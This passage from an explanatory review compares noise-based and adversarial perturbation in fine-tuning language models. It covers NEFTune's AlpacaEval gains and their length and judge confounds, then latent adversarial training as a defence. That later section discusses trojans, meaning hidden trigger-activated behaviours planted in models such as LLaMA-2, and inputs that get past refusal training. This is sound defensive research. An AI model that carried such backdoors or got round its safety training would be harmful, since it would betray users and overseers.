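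Jain and colleagues took the scaling rule from FreeLB and related adversarial methods, but there is no search. They measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which a strong language model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003. The score is the share of comparisons that the new model wins. These are the scores for LLaMA-2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4:

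| Training data | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% |

The 35-point jump on Alpaca made the method famous, but its size depends heavily on the judge. When ChatGPT was the judge, the score for models trained on the same data rose 14 points, from 48.3% to 62.6%. Jain and colleagues also tried three noise levels and reported the one with the best AlpacaEval score, which slightly favours the noisy models.

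Noise also made the answers much longer, from an average of 375 to 1,062 characters on Alpaca, and judges tend to prefer long answers. To find out how much of the gain came from length, Jain and colleagues asked an earlier LLaMA model trained without noise for long, comprehensive answers. Its score rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 62% for the model trained with noise. Forcing it to match that model's answer length gave only 39%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but asking for more detail recovered about half of it without noise.

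The researchers also judged 140 pairs of answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They preferred the noisy model in 88 cases and the ordinary one in 30, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, the noisy model's win rate was 75%, well below the 93% from a similar direct comparison judged by GPT-4.

Scores hardly changed on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, so NEFTune changed how the models answered without making them noticeably better informed. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation, but they suggest that ordinary tuning makes models copy the training answers too closely, including their length and wording. Consistent with this, the model tuned with noise had a higher loss on its training data, a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and answers that shared fewer word sequences with the training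 answers.

The gains were less reliable in a form of tuning that saves memory by storing the model at low precision. With α = 5, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca improved from 26.7% to 31.4%, but a 30-billion-parameter one improved only from 41.06% to 41.12%. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), which applied the method to medical models, reports that α = 5 gave the best results of the values tried. However, the paper prints the noise scale as √(α/(Ld)), which at α = 5 is less than half the original scale, so the two settings may not be the same.

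Jain and colleagues made one direct comparison between random noise (NEFTune) and an adversarial method (FreeLB). On Evol-Instruct, the earlier LLaMA model scored 62.3% without perturbations, 63.5% with a tuned version of FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune, as judged by ChatGPT. Noise scored higher, but the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and with 805 requests a difference of two or three points could be chance.

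### Perturbing hidden activations for safety

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but someone may later find an input that gets past this training. Ordinary adversarial training needs examples of such inputs, or a way to find them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden activations instead. The idea is that a middle layer represents concepts more compactly than the text does, so searching for perturbations there may trigger an unwanted behaviour even if nobody knows which words would.

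Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g, and solve

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

The formula is the same as for adversarial training, except that δ is added at a later point in the network. A budget is even less meaningful here than for embeddings, because each unit in a hidden layer has its own typical range. Casper and colleagues tried adjusting the norm for these ranges, but it made no clear difference. They also kept every perturbed activation between the lowest and highest values in the current batch. They acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle.

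Their experiments include a control that FreeLB and SMART lacked, with random perturbations at the same layer and of the same norm as the adversarial ones. They first gave each network trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then fine-tuned the network on clean data with random latent perturbations, ordinary adversarial training (which, for text, perturbed the embeddings) or LAT. None of the methods used the triggers. They ran each method with several budgets to compare the trade-offs between clean performance and robustness.

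On ImageNet, for every run with random perturbations or ordinary adversarial training, some LAT run was at least as good on both clean accuracy and robustness. This held for robustness to trojans and for robustness to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Most versions of ordinary adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to those 18 attacks.

The results for language were less clear. One task was to recognise text that describes someone being injured, and the test included passages people had written to fool such classifiers. LAT gave the best results where clean and robust performance were evenly balanced, but it didn't always beat random perturbations. Casper and colleagues show the results for random perturbations only in graphs. Their headline figures, such as a 1.1% larger improvement in the overall trade-off on the injury task, compare LAT with ordinary adversarial training.

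They also fine-tuned a LLaMA-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters to forget undesirable text and trojans. With the same trojans, LAT removed them better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, LAT, ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations all made a trojan more entrenched. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

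In this experiment, the perturbations were chosen only to raise the loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version, which directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. Random noise can't be targeted this way, because aiming it at a behaviour requires some information about the model.

### Is noise enough when nobody is attacking?

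In the text-classification experiments, adversarial perturbations clearly beat noise on clean error, in two separate implementations. This contradicts the first half of the rule that R3F and NEFTune suggest, that noise is enough for ordinary performance and a search is necessary only against an adversary. The network had already learned from unlabelled text, so pretraining alone doesn't remove the need for a search. The perturbations were about 2% of the length of the text's embeddings, which is large enough to matter. R3F's match with SMART is weaker evidence for the rule if neither method's perturbations have much effect. NEFTune's noise is much larger, but it improved the judged quality of answers without changing results on the multiple-choice tests.

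There is little direct evidence from language models that a defence needs a search. Jiang and colleagues found that SMART raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% on questions that people had written to fool earlier models, but they had no random-noise control. Casper and colleagues included one, and on text the noise sometimes worked as well as the search. The evidence still comes mainly from experiments with images, where attacks are easier to run and noise training fails against them by a wide margin.
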